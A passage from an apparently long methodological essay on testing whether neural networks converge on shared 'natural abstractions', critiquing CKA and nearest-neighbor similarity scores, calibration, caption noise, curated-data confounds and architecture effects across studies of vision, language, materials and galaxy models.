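|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without self-similarities | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

So most of the trend toward higher CKA agreement with increasing capability came from the artifacts, while the trend in shared neighborhoods is almost unchanged. CKA still found agreement, since all 204 pairings scored above chance on it as well as on shared neighbors.

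Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighborhoods and not on global arrangement. But CKA differs from the neighbor score in two ways, because it covers the whole arrangement rather than local neighborhoods and depends on distances rather than only on which inputs are close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates these two differences with a measure that covers the whole arrangement but doesn't use distances in the score. For each network, it joins the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects them all, and then counts the links that two networks' trees share. After calibration, this score also rises with capacity, and its rank correlation with the neighbor score across the 204 pairings is 0.968.

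Part of that match is built in, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its single nearest neighbor, and these make up at least half of its links. The tree is therefore less global than it looks, though its other links do have to connect separate clusters.

The evidence on distances is stronger. The same study gave less credit for a shared link or neighbor the more the two networks disagreed about its length. Scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original level when a mismatch of about 10% cut the credit by nearly two thirds, and to less than 6% when a 1% mismatch did so. A stricter rule inevitably lowers scores, so the more informative result is that their rise with capacity also flattened. As capacity grows, agreement on how alike things are increases much less than agreement on which things are alike.

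Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation that would fit the natural abstraction hypothesis. In their model, every network encodes roughly the same list of attributes for an object, such as "furry" and "four-legged", by adding up one direction for each attribute. Networks differ in how much weight they give each attribute. Two objects that share many attributes will therefore be neighbors in every good network, though the exact distances will vary. As evidence, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct another network's activity from a few active features out of a large dictionary. The reconstructed vision and language representations often agreed with each other better than the originals.

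They also dispute that chance explains why wider networks agree better. They argue that real representations are far from random noise, and that a wider network may agree better because it has room to keep its attributes apart. Both effects could be present. But shuffling directly measures the agreement due to chance, and in real networks that agreement does rise with width, so we can't tell from a raw CKA score how much of the rise is genuine.

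### Noise that lowers the score

Noise in the inputs biases scores downward. A caption mentions some of what is in a picture and leaves out the rest, so a language model that reads one caption has less to go on than a vision model that sees the image. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, estimated the effect by using several captions of each picture. If captions differ from one another at random, the CKA we observe is

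observed CKA = corrected CKA × reliability of images × reliability of captions

where reliability is 1 if a single image or caption pins down the network's average response to the scene. For the language model Pythia-6.9B and a large vision model, on 3,200 photographs with one caption each, the observed CKA was 0.407. The captions' reliability was 0.606 and the images' was 1, so the corrected value is 0.672. The neighbor score suffers as well. It rose from 0.118 with one caption to 0.211 with the average of five. Even then, the two networks shared only about two of each picture's ten nearest neighbors.

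The correction can change which model looks best. On video clips, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had a higher raw score than any of the language models with about 7 billion parameters because it responded more consistently to different wordings. After correction, it scored below Pythia-6.9B. Raw scores can also mislead about trends with size. Within the Pythia family, the raw score falls as models grow, almost entirely because larger models react more to the wording of each caption. Kutlu suggests that effects like this may help explain why Koepke and colleagues (2026) found no rise in alignment among newer models.

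Giving two language models the same caption can also raise their similarity score, because their inputs then share wording as well as the scene described. Across 120 pairs of language models, the median raw CKA was 0.574 when both read the same caption and 0.193 when they read different captions of the same picture. A test of whether two language models share an abstraction of the scene should therefore give them different descriptions of it and average the results over several descriptions.

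Rare inputs add another kind of noise. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones, as expected if networks estimate common words more accurately. They also found that subtracting the average activity and scaling every vector to the same length consistently raised agreement. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which words to use and how to prepare the data.

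### Mappings that find agreement anywhere

Some researchers fit a map from one network's activity to the other's and score how well it predicts. This solves the problem of the two gear networks, since a linear map can rescale rotation and temperature to give perfect agreement. But a flexible enough map will produce agreement between any two networks.

This can happen even with linear maps. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a linear map can usually fit any target exactly, including random numbers, so only its predictions on new inputs are informative. The problem is worse with nonlinear maps. If a layer preserves all the information about its input, a powerful enough map can recompute from it anything that the other network computes. For example, it would recover temperature from a layer that had only copied the positions and velocities of all the molecules.

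Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a related result about matching networks to algorithms. A researcher who suspects that a network solves a task by computing certain intermediate values trains a map to locate those values in the network's activity. To test the match, the researcher replaces one located value with the value from another input and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves the task can be matched in this way to any algorithm that solves it, under a few mild assumptions (chiefly that no layer loses information about the input).

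In one set of experiments, networks could match a proposed algorithm without being able to solve the task. One task was to complete sentences such as: "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a nonlinear map, language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. The smallest models never learned the task, but after training they still matched the algorithm, though less accurately than with random weights. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

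These scores came from new inputs, so testing on held-out data isn't a sufficient safeguard. The experimenter should also limit the map to a simple family in advance and run the same procedure on an untrained network. The complexity of the map is also informative. Sutter and colleagues found that increasingly simple maps were enough as training went on, which suggests that training had made the relevant values easier to read. A linear map that recovers temperature from trained networks but not from untrained ones would be a suitable result for a claim about natural abstractions.

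### Same behavior, different representations

Networks that behave the same way can have different internal representations, and the reverse is also true. The simplest case is a network with two linear layers, which turns an input x into the internal representation W₁x and then into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation to QW₁x but leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. Two networks can also share W₁, and so have identical representations, but behave differently because their values of W₂ differ.

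Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that two networks can give images the same labels while representing them very differently. They trained an ordinary nonlinear network to recognize handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its internal activity for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network still gave every training image the same label as before.

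Normal training wouldn't produce elephants, so something must favor representations that reflect the task. Braun and colleagues examined three candidates in the linear case and found that only coping with small random errors in the weights requires such representations. Doing well on new data and coping with noisy inputs don't. Large activity magnifies errors in W₂, and large values in W₂ magnify errors in the activity, so the most robust solutions keep both small. These solutions all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs and differ only by rotations and reflections, which CKA ignores.

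Agreement in representation is therefore evidence beyond agreement in behavior, but the extra agreement may come from a shared inductive bias toward small or robust weights. That bias could still lead the networks to natural abstractions, and we can't tell from the similarity score alone whether it did.

### Which measure for which claim

CKA and the neighbor score each summarize a whole representation, while most of the sub-claims are about particular abstractions.

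| Claim | Suitable measurement | Why a whole-representation score falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **1a.** Learners use subsets of the same abstractions | Match individual features across many learners, with a threshold fixed in advance, and see whether the total levels off. | Two learners with different subsets score low even if 1a is true. |
| **1b.** The set is roughly discrete | Compare single features without allowing rotations. | Rotating (rotation, temperature) into two mixtures leaves both scores at 1. |
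| **1c.** General learners can acquire all of them | Count the examples a learner needs to pick up a new concept. | The score covers only what the learner already represents. |
| **1d.** People and machines are among these learners | Compare a network's nearest neighbors with the items people judge most alike, calibrated by shuffling. | A high score may reflect a few coarse categories, so the items should also differ within categories. |
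| **Natural latents exist** | Predict the latent variable from each part of the system separately, and check that the parts are independent once it is known. | The score compares two learners, not two parts of the world. |

The row for 1b matters for much of the published evidence. A score that ignores rotations of the representation space can't distinguish networks that represent rotation and temperature separately from networks that blend them, so even a perfect result on CKA or shared neighbors doesn't test 1b.

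A similarity score also can't show that a network uses what it represents. That takes an intervention, such as changing the supposed temperature signal and checking that the network's predictions change as expected. The score also can't show that the shared structure is a good summary. Two networks that both copied every pixel of their input would agree perfectly but would have abstracted nothing. Calibration removes only chance agreement, so it can't distinguish two peoples' agreement on the Southern Cross, a pattern that depends on viewing the stars from Earth, from their agreement on the Pleiades, a physical cluster.

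## Ruling out shared human-curated data

Much of the agreement that survives calibration may come from the networks' training data, and people chose nearly all of that data. Two networks may both represent dogs because dogs are a natural category, or because people photograph dogs, write about them and label the pictures "dog". To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to know where human choices enter the data and which of those choices remain after each control.

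### Where human choices enter

Text contains the most human curation. A network that learns to predict the next word has to learn which things a language has words for, and generations of speakers settled that. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that words don't simply reflect divisions already present in nature. A vocabulary contains thousands of abstractions that earlier speakers worked out, and these are much easier to learn than to reinvent. They give the example of number words, a system that hardly anyone could invent but that children learn with the rest of their language. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if everyone around them counts.

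The example poses a difficulty for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Exact number is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, since seven stones remain seven however someone arranges them. But if people rarely learn it without number words, finding it in a language model is no evidence that learners discover it for themselves. Like the honeybees' dance, the example supports claim 1c at most.

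Photographs contain human choices too. People point cameras at things they care about, put them near the middle of the frame and keep the pictures that come out well. A network trained on such pictures gets many examples of whole dogs and very few of bare gravel. Labels and captions then name the dog. Lupyan and colleagues cite work in which adding language greatly improved the match between a vision network's visual representations and people's. If a vision network has learned from captions, its agreement with people is therefore weak evidence for claim 1d.

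### Why captioned photographs can't settle the question

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from captioned photographs, which *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used to show growing agreement between vision and language models. After recalibration by Gröger and colleagues, the trend in shared neighbors remained but the CKA trend disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the CKA trend may have disappeared only because of how the calibration treated layers.

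The original result was striking because many of the language models had been trained only on text. But a photograph and its caption have two causes in common, the scene and the people who recorded it. Someone captioning a picture of a dog on a wet street writes "a dog crossing the road" and leaves out the cracks in the asphalt and the angle of the shadows. The language model places this caption near other captions about dogs, and the vision model, trained on thousands of carefully framed photographs of dogs, places the picture near other pictures of dogs. The two models would share neighbors whether the grouping came from the world or from human habits of looking and describing.

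Changing the training data would remove only part of this confound. Even if two networks had learned from data that nobody had selected, a captioned test set would compare them only on scenes people chose to photograph and details they chose to mention. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations align across kinds of data, but that inferring a Platonic reality behind them is unmotivated. That objection seems right for captioned photographs.

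### Varying the overlap

Experimenters can measure how much shared data matters by varying it. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on datasets of equal size, and varied the proportion of examples the two datasets had in common from none to all. They tested image classifiers, small language models and networks that compress and reconstruct images, using ten random seeds for images and six for text. CKA generally rose with the overlap, on both familiar and unfamiliar test data. The few exceptions were among the image-reconstruction networks, which Li and colleagues suggest were too small to learn rich representations.

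A second experiment changed only the labels. Both networks were trained on the same images, each with a shape, a digit and a color. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to classify the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned to classify two attributes, one of which they shared, and at the highest level both learned all three. CKA between the networks rose with each increase in overlap.

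So it seems that human labels can make networks more alike even when the images stay the same. But the experiment also changed the number of classes, from 8 for networks that name only the shape to 800 for those that name all three attributes. The networks at the highest level had to keep more information about each image, which could make them more similar whatever their labels had in common. A cleaner comparison would hold the number of classes at 80. In one pair, both networks would name shape and digit. In the other, one network would name shape and digit and the other shape and color.

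Li and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared labels and 0.747 when both increased together. These values measure how closely similarity follows overlap, not how large the effect is. They also come from different datasets and mixtures of networks, so they are a poor guide to which cause matters more. In two of the experiments that increased both, image classifiers agreed more on familiar images when they shared fewer classes.

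When Li and colleagues trained networks on sets with no examples in common, the sets still came from a single collection that the same people had gathered and labelled. The agreement that remains between the networks can therefore come from how those people chose and labelled the pictures, even though it can't come from memorizing the same ones.

### Four ways out

Each of the alternatives to ordinary shared data removes some human choices and leaves others.

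| Source of data | What it removes | What the learners may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint datasets | Examples in common | The curators' interests, the categories and the style of photograph |
| Unlabelled sensor data, such as satellite images | Labels, captions and most deliberate framing | Decisions about where to aim the sensor, its resolution and the wavelengths it records |
| Scientific measurements | Most everyday categories | Instruments, theories and lists of things worth measuring |
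| Artificial worlds | The selection of real scenes and objects | The programmer's choice of objects and rules |

*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) has a useful design for the second row. It retrained one vision architecture three times, each time on 10 million images of a different kind: images centered on things people care about, satellite images, and microscope images of cells. The study compared these networks with human brains, but an experimenter could also compare them with one another, using test images from a fourth source.

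Good performance on an unfamiliar source can't replace that comparison. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large vision model that learned from web images without labels and was very competitive on satellite tasks, even against a version trained on satellite images. What it learned from the web evidently carries over to satellite images. But two networks can perform equally well with different representations, and people chose the categories used for scoring in the satellite tasks.

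In an artificial world, the experimenter can calculate the natural latents from the rules. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) proposes that sufficiently capable networks that learn to predict the same environment will converge on one representation, and reports supporting evidence, with limits that depend on architecture. It used the DINO World Model, which predicts how a scene will change without redrawing it. In its original form, that system relies on a vision network already trained on ordinary images, so human selection of those images can still influence the representations even if the environment is artificial. Training every part from scratch would remove this confound.

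The programmer's influence is harder to remove. If a simulator contains only solid blocks in plain colors, the programmer wrote the abstraction "block" into it, and two networks that learn it have recovered the programmer's concept. It would be better to simulate many small particles under simple rules and see which larger things form. If the particles clump and networks learn to represent the clumps, nobody wrote that concept directly into the simulator.

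### Models of molecules and materials

Human interests don't determine how atoms are arranged, so models of matter should be less exposed to everyday categories. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models. Some take a molecule as a string of characters listing its atoms and bonds, some take the atoms' positions in space, and others work with proteins. The study also includes three general language models. Most comparisons use 50,000 structures per dataset and a version of the nearest-neighbor score that also accounts for how similar the neighbors are.

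Models that read small molecules as strings agreed with models that used the atoms' positions, and this agreement was stronger than that of any vision-language pair in the work of Huh and colleagues. Agreement between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures was nearly twice as strong as the agreement for small molecules. The small molecules were an easy case, however, because they were close to their most stable shapes, so a list of atoms and bonds contained most of the information in the atoms' positions.

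The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more it resembled the best model, UMA Medium. The models may be converging on the physics, but shared training data could also explain the trend. UMA Medium had trained on OMat24, the source of the test materials, and other models trained on OMat24 would be expected both to predict those energies well and to resemble UMA Medium. The trend also appears within single families of models as they grow, which is harder to explain by differences in data, but even these models may be converging on features particular to OMat24.

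Training data had a strong influence. On familiar materials, models with different architectures trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same architecture trained on different data. This fits Betker's impression that networks converge on their dataset.

The pattern reversed outside the training distribution. Edamadaka and colleagues tested the materials models on OMol25, a collection of molecules, many large and complex, that were very different from most of the models' training data. Almost all the models performed poorly, and their representations grouped by architecture. The representations shared fewer close neighbors than they did on materials like those in the training data, but the information they contained was more similar overall. The researchers conclude that the models had collapsed onto similar representations that left out important features of the molecules.

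Models can therefore agree because they are missing the same things. Alongside every similarity score, an experimenter should report how well the learners perform on the test inputs, and give little weight to agreement between learners that perform badly. The collapse doesn't refute the hypothesis, because these models may not have had enough varied data to learn abstractions that apply to all matter. If so, models with broader training should do better on new kinds of matter and still agree.

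Human theory also entered through the training targets. Most of the models that use atomic positions learned from energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximate way to work out how electrons behave. Models that learn from the same approximation may also learn its errors. One model, MACE-OFF, was trained on a different dataset that used a different kind of approximation. It predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues see this as a sign that it generalizes poorly, and a rival model does beat it on a broader benchmark. But we would also expect MACE-OFF to differ if the others agree because of their data. Training one architecture on several approximations would help decide between these explanations.

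### Models of galaxies

Astronomy allows a stronger control, because a network trained almost entirely on other data can be tested on galaxies. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) examined eleven families of models. Only two were trained mainly on astronomical data, one on galaxy images and the other, Specformer, on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. The rest were trained on everyday images, video or text, though some of the datasets collected from the web may have included a few galaxies.

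The researchers first checked whether the models contained information about the galaxies' physical properties. For 45,000 galaxies, they fitted linear maps from each model's activity to the galaxy's mass in stars, its rate of star formation relative to that mass, and its redshift, which indicates distance. Larger models generally did better. With images from the James Webb Space Telescope, the largest video model, which had learned from everyday scenes, accounted for 81% of the variation in stellar mass, and the largest model trained on galaxy images accounted for 80%.

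The next test gave image models a picture of each galaxy and gave Specformer its spectrum. With 18,600 galaxies and ten neighbors each, chance overlap would be about 0.05%. After calibration, the scores ranged from 0.5% to 1.4%, so even the best pair of models shared only about one neighbor for every seven galaxies. The agreement is real but very weak, and within a model family it was greater for models that recovered the physical properties better.

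Borrell and colleagues go too far in arguing that this agreement must come from shared physical content because images and spectra have essentially no low-level statistics in common. A galaxy's color is roughly its spectrum added up over a few broad bands of wavelength, so a network that registered only color would share some neighbors with one that registered the overall slope of the spectrum. Grouping the galaxies by average color alone would show how much of the 1.4% is not explained by color.

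They also tested whether the physical properties contribute to agreement. For 21 pairs of image models, they removed the directions that encoded the three properties. Shared neighbors fell by an average of 7% and CKA by 21%. When they removed the same number of random directions instead, shared neighbors rose by 7% and CKA stayed the same. The physical properties therefore account for part of the agreement, but most of it remained without them. Both families of models in this test had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the result helps to show what the models agree about, but not whether they would agree without human-curated data.

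### Instruments and theories as filters

The galaxy study also contains a pattern that, like the Southern Cross, depends on the observer. Across the models, the direction for greater mass pointed partly the same way as the direction for greater redshift. Borrell and colleagues attribute this mainly to a selection effect. Distant galaxies look fainter, so telescopes detect only the brighter ones, which tend to be more massive. Much of the link between mass and distance that the models share therefore comes from the telescope's location and sensitivity.

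*An Ontology of Representations* builds a general objection from such cases. Ordinary cameras record the narrow band of light that people can see, and microphones the range that people can hear. Scientific instruments detect more, but people design them according to theories. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because their theory predicted the Higgs boson, and the theory also helped them choose which energies to search. People then decide which measurements to keep. Agreement between networks on data from many instruments may therefore reflect only the world as people measure it. The essay suggests that a network trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics might form concepts that correspond to nothing on the human scale.

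Every dataset involves some selection, but that doesn't mean the selection causes the agreement. People design thermometers without choosing the readings. Physicists used theory to decide where to look for the Higgs boson, but the theory could not make it appear. An instrument limits which parts of the world a learner can find out about. Within those limits, the structure of the data can still come from the world.

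Experimenters can test this by changing the filter. In the galaxy study, they could include only galaxies bright enough to be visible at every distance covered. If the link between mass and redshift then disappeared, it came from the telescope's limit. They could also compare networks trained on data from instruments that depend on different physics, such as weather radar, which detects echoes from raindrops, and barometers, which measure air pressure. If both networks came to encode the position of a storm's center, no single instrument could explain the match, though people would still have decided to measure storms.

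### Removing human selection but keeping the world

A defender of the hypothesis can also reply that it assumes learners share the same world, as Wentworth told Harwood. A network that has seen only quantum events and one that has seen only galaxies may well form different concepts, and this wouldn't count against the hypothesis. The experimenter has to remove the human choices while keeping the shared environment.

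One way to rule out shared human curation is to collect data by a rule that doesn't depend on what is there. A camera could take pictures at random places, times and angles, or a telescope could record everything in a strip of sky. Each learner should get different examples, preferably from a different kind of sensor, and the test inputs should be collected by the same rule. Such data would contain a lot of gravel and empty sky, so the learners might need far more of it to learn anything about objects such as dogs.

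The experimenter could also vary the amount of human selection, as Li and colleagues varied overlap. Some pairs of networks would train only on pictures that people chose to take, some only on randomly aimed pictures, and others on mixtures. The experimenter would add data until all the networks did equally well on the same tasks. If agreement fell to the level of untrained networks as the share of chosen pictures fell to zero, human selection would be the likely cause of the agreement. If agreement stayed well above that level, selection could not fully explain it.

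The effect of language requires a separate control. Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing networks that learn from language with networks that learn only from other data. They predict that the networks without language could match the kinds of intelligence found in other animals but would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. Concepts that appear in both groups are better candidates for natural abstractions. A concept that appears only in the networks trained on language may be a cultural invention, or it may be natural but hard to find, as exact number seems to be. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by applying the teaching test for claim 1c, without words, to the networks that lack the concept.

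## Ruling out shared architecture

Even if nobody selected their training data, two networks could agree because they share an architecture. The architecture determines which parts of the input a network can combine, and this can make networks similar before they learn anything. One basic control is to compare untrained networks with the same architectures, which shows how much similarity arises without learning. Another is to compare trained networks with different architectures to see whether they still agree.

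### Similarity without learning

Consider a single layer with random weights. It multiplies each input x by a matrix W with d rows, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. For any two inputs, on average over the choice of weights,

(Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ) = xᵢ · xⱼ

and the typical error shrinks as d grows. So the layer changes the coordinates but roughly preserves how similar the inputs are to one another. A second layer with different random weights preserves the same similarities, and if both layers are wide, CKA between them will be close to 1. Unlike the width artifact, this is real agreement about the inputs. But the layers inherited it from the inputs and learned nothing.

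Real architectures also influence which similarities between inputs a network preserves. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Even random filters respond differently to a brick wall and a clear sky, so two untrained convolutional networks will both tend to give pictures of brick walls similar representations.

Transformers, the design behind most language models, use attention, which lets each token (a word or piece of a word) take in information from other tokens. Many have a causal mask, which limits each token to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. With random weights, each token attends almost equally to all the tokens available to it, so the last one receives roughly an average of the text. Texts that share many words get similar averages in any such network. Residual connections add each layer's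 output to its input, so these early similarities persist into later layers.

Causal designs can also mislead an experimenter who compares trained networks. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Fernando Cárdenas Piepereit averaged each model's activity over all tokens and at first got a similarity of about 1 for almost any two words. The first token's activity was so large, whatever the word, that it dominated the average, so that token had to be left out.

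### Untrained and trained language models

The main evidence that architecture produces convergence comes from *Convergence Without Understanding*, by Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang. Their core set was 14 language models from eight families, or 91 pairs. They gave the models 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense, and recorded the activity at the last token of each problem.

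Usama and Chang found that CKA was higher between untrained versions of the models they compared (0.864) than between the trained ones (0.612). The share of common neighbors (with k = 5) was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435. They conclude that the models start out similar because of their shared design and that training makes them less similar. They attribute the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared data statistics, and don't consider it evidence of convergence on a common model of reality.

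Usama and Chang also found more agreement between models on problems that most of them got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The gap was almost the same when they added two models with about 70 billion parameters. It was clear in science and misconceptions but negligible in common sense, and it reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. They say they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs its own test.

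They suggest that attention explains the general pattern. In the six models they examined, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved. Diffuse attention averages over the text, much as an untrained network does, so on a hard problem a trained model may default to what its architecture does with any input. The materials models in the previous section also resembled one another when they failed.

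Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models was 0.875 in the earlier layers and 0.274 in the later ones. They take this to mean that the models encode problems in similar ways but work out the answers differently. A classifier trained on one model predicted whether another would be right with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the signal the classifier used changed only 1.5% of a model's answers, or 5.5% in a larger set of problems.

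### Testing the reading

Part of the 0.864 may come from the width artifact. Models of this size typically have between 1,500 and 5,000 units per layer (d). With 800 problems (n), the formula d/(n + d) gives pure noise a score of 0.65 at 1,500 units and 0.86 at 5,000. Training also tends to concentrate activity in fewer directions, which lowers the chance score, so the two raw scores probably have different chance levels.

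But the artifact can't explain the neighbor scores. The untrained models scored 0.592, while chance is 5/799, or about 0.006. Even if every neighbor came from the same benchmark, chance would be only 5/199, or 0.025. The untrained models place many of the same individual problems near each other, presumably because some problems share more words than others.

An experimenter should calibrate the CKA scores by shuffling, separately for the trained models, the untrained models and each level of difficulty. The shuffle should stay within each benchmark, because otherwise two networks could score above chance just by separating arithmetic problems from science questions, which differ in format. The difficulty gap would probably remain after calibration, since it also appears in the neighbor score (0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones). Usama and Chang also found that CKA is higher on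 problems where two models give different answers (0.951) than where they give the same one (0.906). I am less sure this result would remain, because the number of problems in each group varies from pair to pair, and smaller groups have higher chance scores.

The choice of layers is a bigger difficulty. In the same study, trained models had a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, where each token first becomes a list of numbers, but 0.944 in the middle layers, above the untrained average of 0.864. The trained average of 0.612 seems to combine layers that agree closely with layers that hardly agree, so it doesn't show that training makes models less similar at every layer. The zero may not reflect real disagreement. If every prompt ended with the same token, as prompts for such models often do, that token's embedding would be identical for all 800 problems, leaving no variation to compare.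 The study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the later layers. A fair test would compare trained and untrained networks layer by layer.

Cárdenas Piepereit's study includes the same control for one pair of language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, and the two measures disagree about it.

| Study | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang, 91 pairs | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
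| | Shared neighbors | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, one pair, middle layers | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| | Shared neighbors | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the very low CKA for trained models to a few units with very large activations, which dominate CKA but affect the neighbor score less. That doesn't explain why the neighbor scores in the two studies show opposite results. The most likely reason is that the studies used different inputs. Usama and Chang used whole problems, which an untrained network can match by their shared words. Cárdenas Piepereit used short concepts related in meaning but not in wording. Trained Qwen2 placed topically related concepts closer together than chance at all five layers tested, whereas none of the 20 tests on untrained models was significant. An untrained network can evidently preserve similarities in wording, but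 it hasn't learned which different words are related.

In vision models, training seems to matter much more for alignment than architecture does. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained models align 30 to 100 times as strongly as randomly initialized versions of the same models, on both of its measures.

Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one therefore does not isolate the agreement that comes from learning. Two untrained networks might agree about which photographs are mostly green and, after training, agree slightly less closely about which contain animals. The trained score would be lower, but it would reflect something learned. A better procedure is to remove from each trained representation whatever the untrained networks' activity can predict, and then compare what is left. Gröger and colleagues mention a related method that uses regression to remove the effects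 of shared input statistics.

Architecture may also influence which networks end up most alike, even where training raises agreement overall. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) measured the neighbors that different families of networks shared before and after training. Pairs of families that shared more neighbors before training tended to share more afterward, with a correlation of 0.69 across 21 pairs of vision families and 0.91 across 42 pairs of text families. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, may partly explain the text result. An untrained language model already has its tokenizer, and models that share a tokenizer often come from developers who also share data and methods.

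### Changing the design

The world-model study from the previous section, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, covers five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze or moving a rope. It pairs each of seven frozen vision networks with its own predictor. Six are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens. The seventh, ResNet18, is a convolutional network.

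The reference was a predictor built on a small version of the transformer DINOv2 and trained for ten rounds. As training went on, predictors built on two other kinds of transformer, MAE and SigLIP, shared more neighbors with it in most tasks. The predictor built on ResNet stayed far from the reference. This pattern remained when the researchers used MAE or SigLIP as the reference, and when they trained for up to 50 rounds, though agreement didn't rise steadily.

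The researchers also checked whether the predictors had inherited their agreement from the vision networks. After one round of training, the predictors mostly agreed with each other less than the vision networks did, but their agreement then often rose. In several tasks, it rose while each predictor was becoming less like its own vision network. This suggests that learning to predict the same environment made the predictors more alike.

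It is much less clear that convolution made ResNet's system differ from the others. All seven predictors were transformers of the same design, so the experiment varied their inputs, not their architecture. The vision networks also differed in how they were trained. ResNet's system planned worst in four of the five tasks. In one that involved pushing an object, it succeeded 26% of the time, while the others succeeded between 68% and 90% of the time. We have little reason to expect a system that hasn't learned how the environment works to agree with the others, whatever its architecture. A cleaner test would train convolutional and transformer systems from scratch in the same environment until they predicted it equally well.

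Cárdenas Piepereit compared architectures more directly, using four language models from different companies. Three have causal masks (Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral), while the fourth, FLAN-T5, has an encoder that lets each token draw on the tokens before and after it. In the middle layers, the causal models had a CKA of 0.16 to 0.42 with one another but no more than 0.11 with FLAN-T5. That is why, as the first section noted, architectural family predicted CKA better than training organization or data source did. The ranges for shared neighbors overlapped, at 0.19 to 0.43 among the causal models and 0.10 to 0.40 with FLAN-T5.

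The study also trained a small network to translate one model's activity into another's. Between causal models, the translation picked out the right question from 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the rate was 5%, which is chance. But FLAN-T5 was the only model of its kind in the study and also had a different training objective, so its attention mask may not explain the difference. Successful translation also did not guarantee that the receiving model could use the result. When Cárdenas Piepereit inserted translated activity into a causal model while it was generating text, the output shifted towards the right question in only one of three model pairs, and in only 23% of that pair's 30 trials.

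In a much larger comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect of architecture. The study covered 162 vision networks and used 50 dimensions to summarize how each one arranged 22,248 photographs of objects. One dimension might be high for animals and another for food. The researchers then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks, using shuffling to calibrate the measure. Untrained networks scored near zero. Among 64 networks trained on the same labelled photographs, including 34 convolutional networks and 21 transformers, architecture made no statistically significant difference to how widely a network's dimensions were shared.

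This is good evidence that learned agreement can cross architectures, and because it matches separate dimensions, it bears on claim 1a more directly than CKA does. It doesn't rule out an influence of design. The estimated effect of design was small, about 7% of the variation between networks, but the uncertainty range extended to 29%. The score also averages over all the other networks, so it could miss a tendency for convolutional networks to resemble one another more than they resemble transformers. Reporting matches within and between architectures separately would show whether they do.

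Architecture could matter because of where it starts a network or because of what it allows throughout training. *Training the Untrainable* (2024) offers a way to separate these effects. It trains one network to match the activity of an untrained network with a different design, so only the untrained network's inductive bias can transfer. *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior* (2026) used such matching to give shallow networks some of the starting geometry of deep ones. An experimenter could give identical networks the starting geometries of several designs, then train them all on the same data. If the differences between the networks disappeared, the starting point would matter little, and any lasting difference between ordinary designs would have to come from what their architectures allow throughout training.

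### How wide a variety

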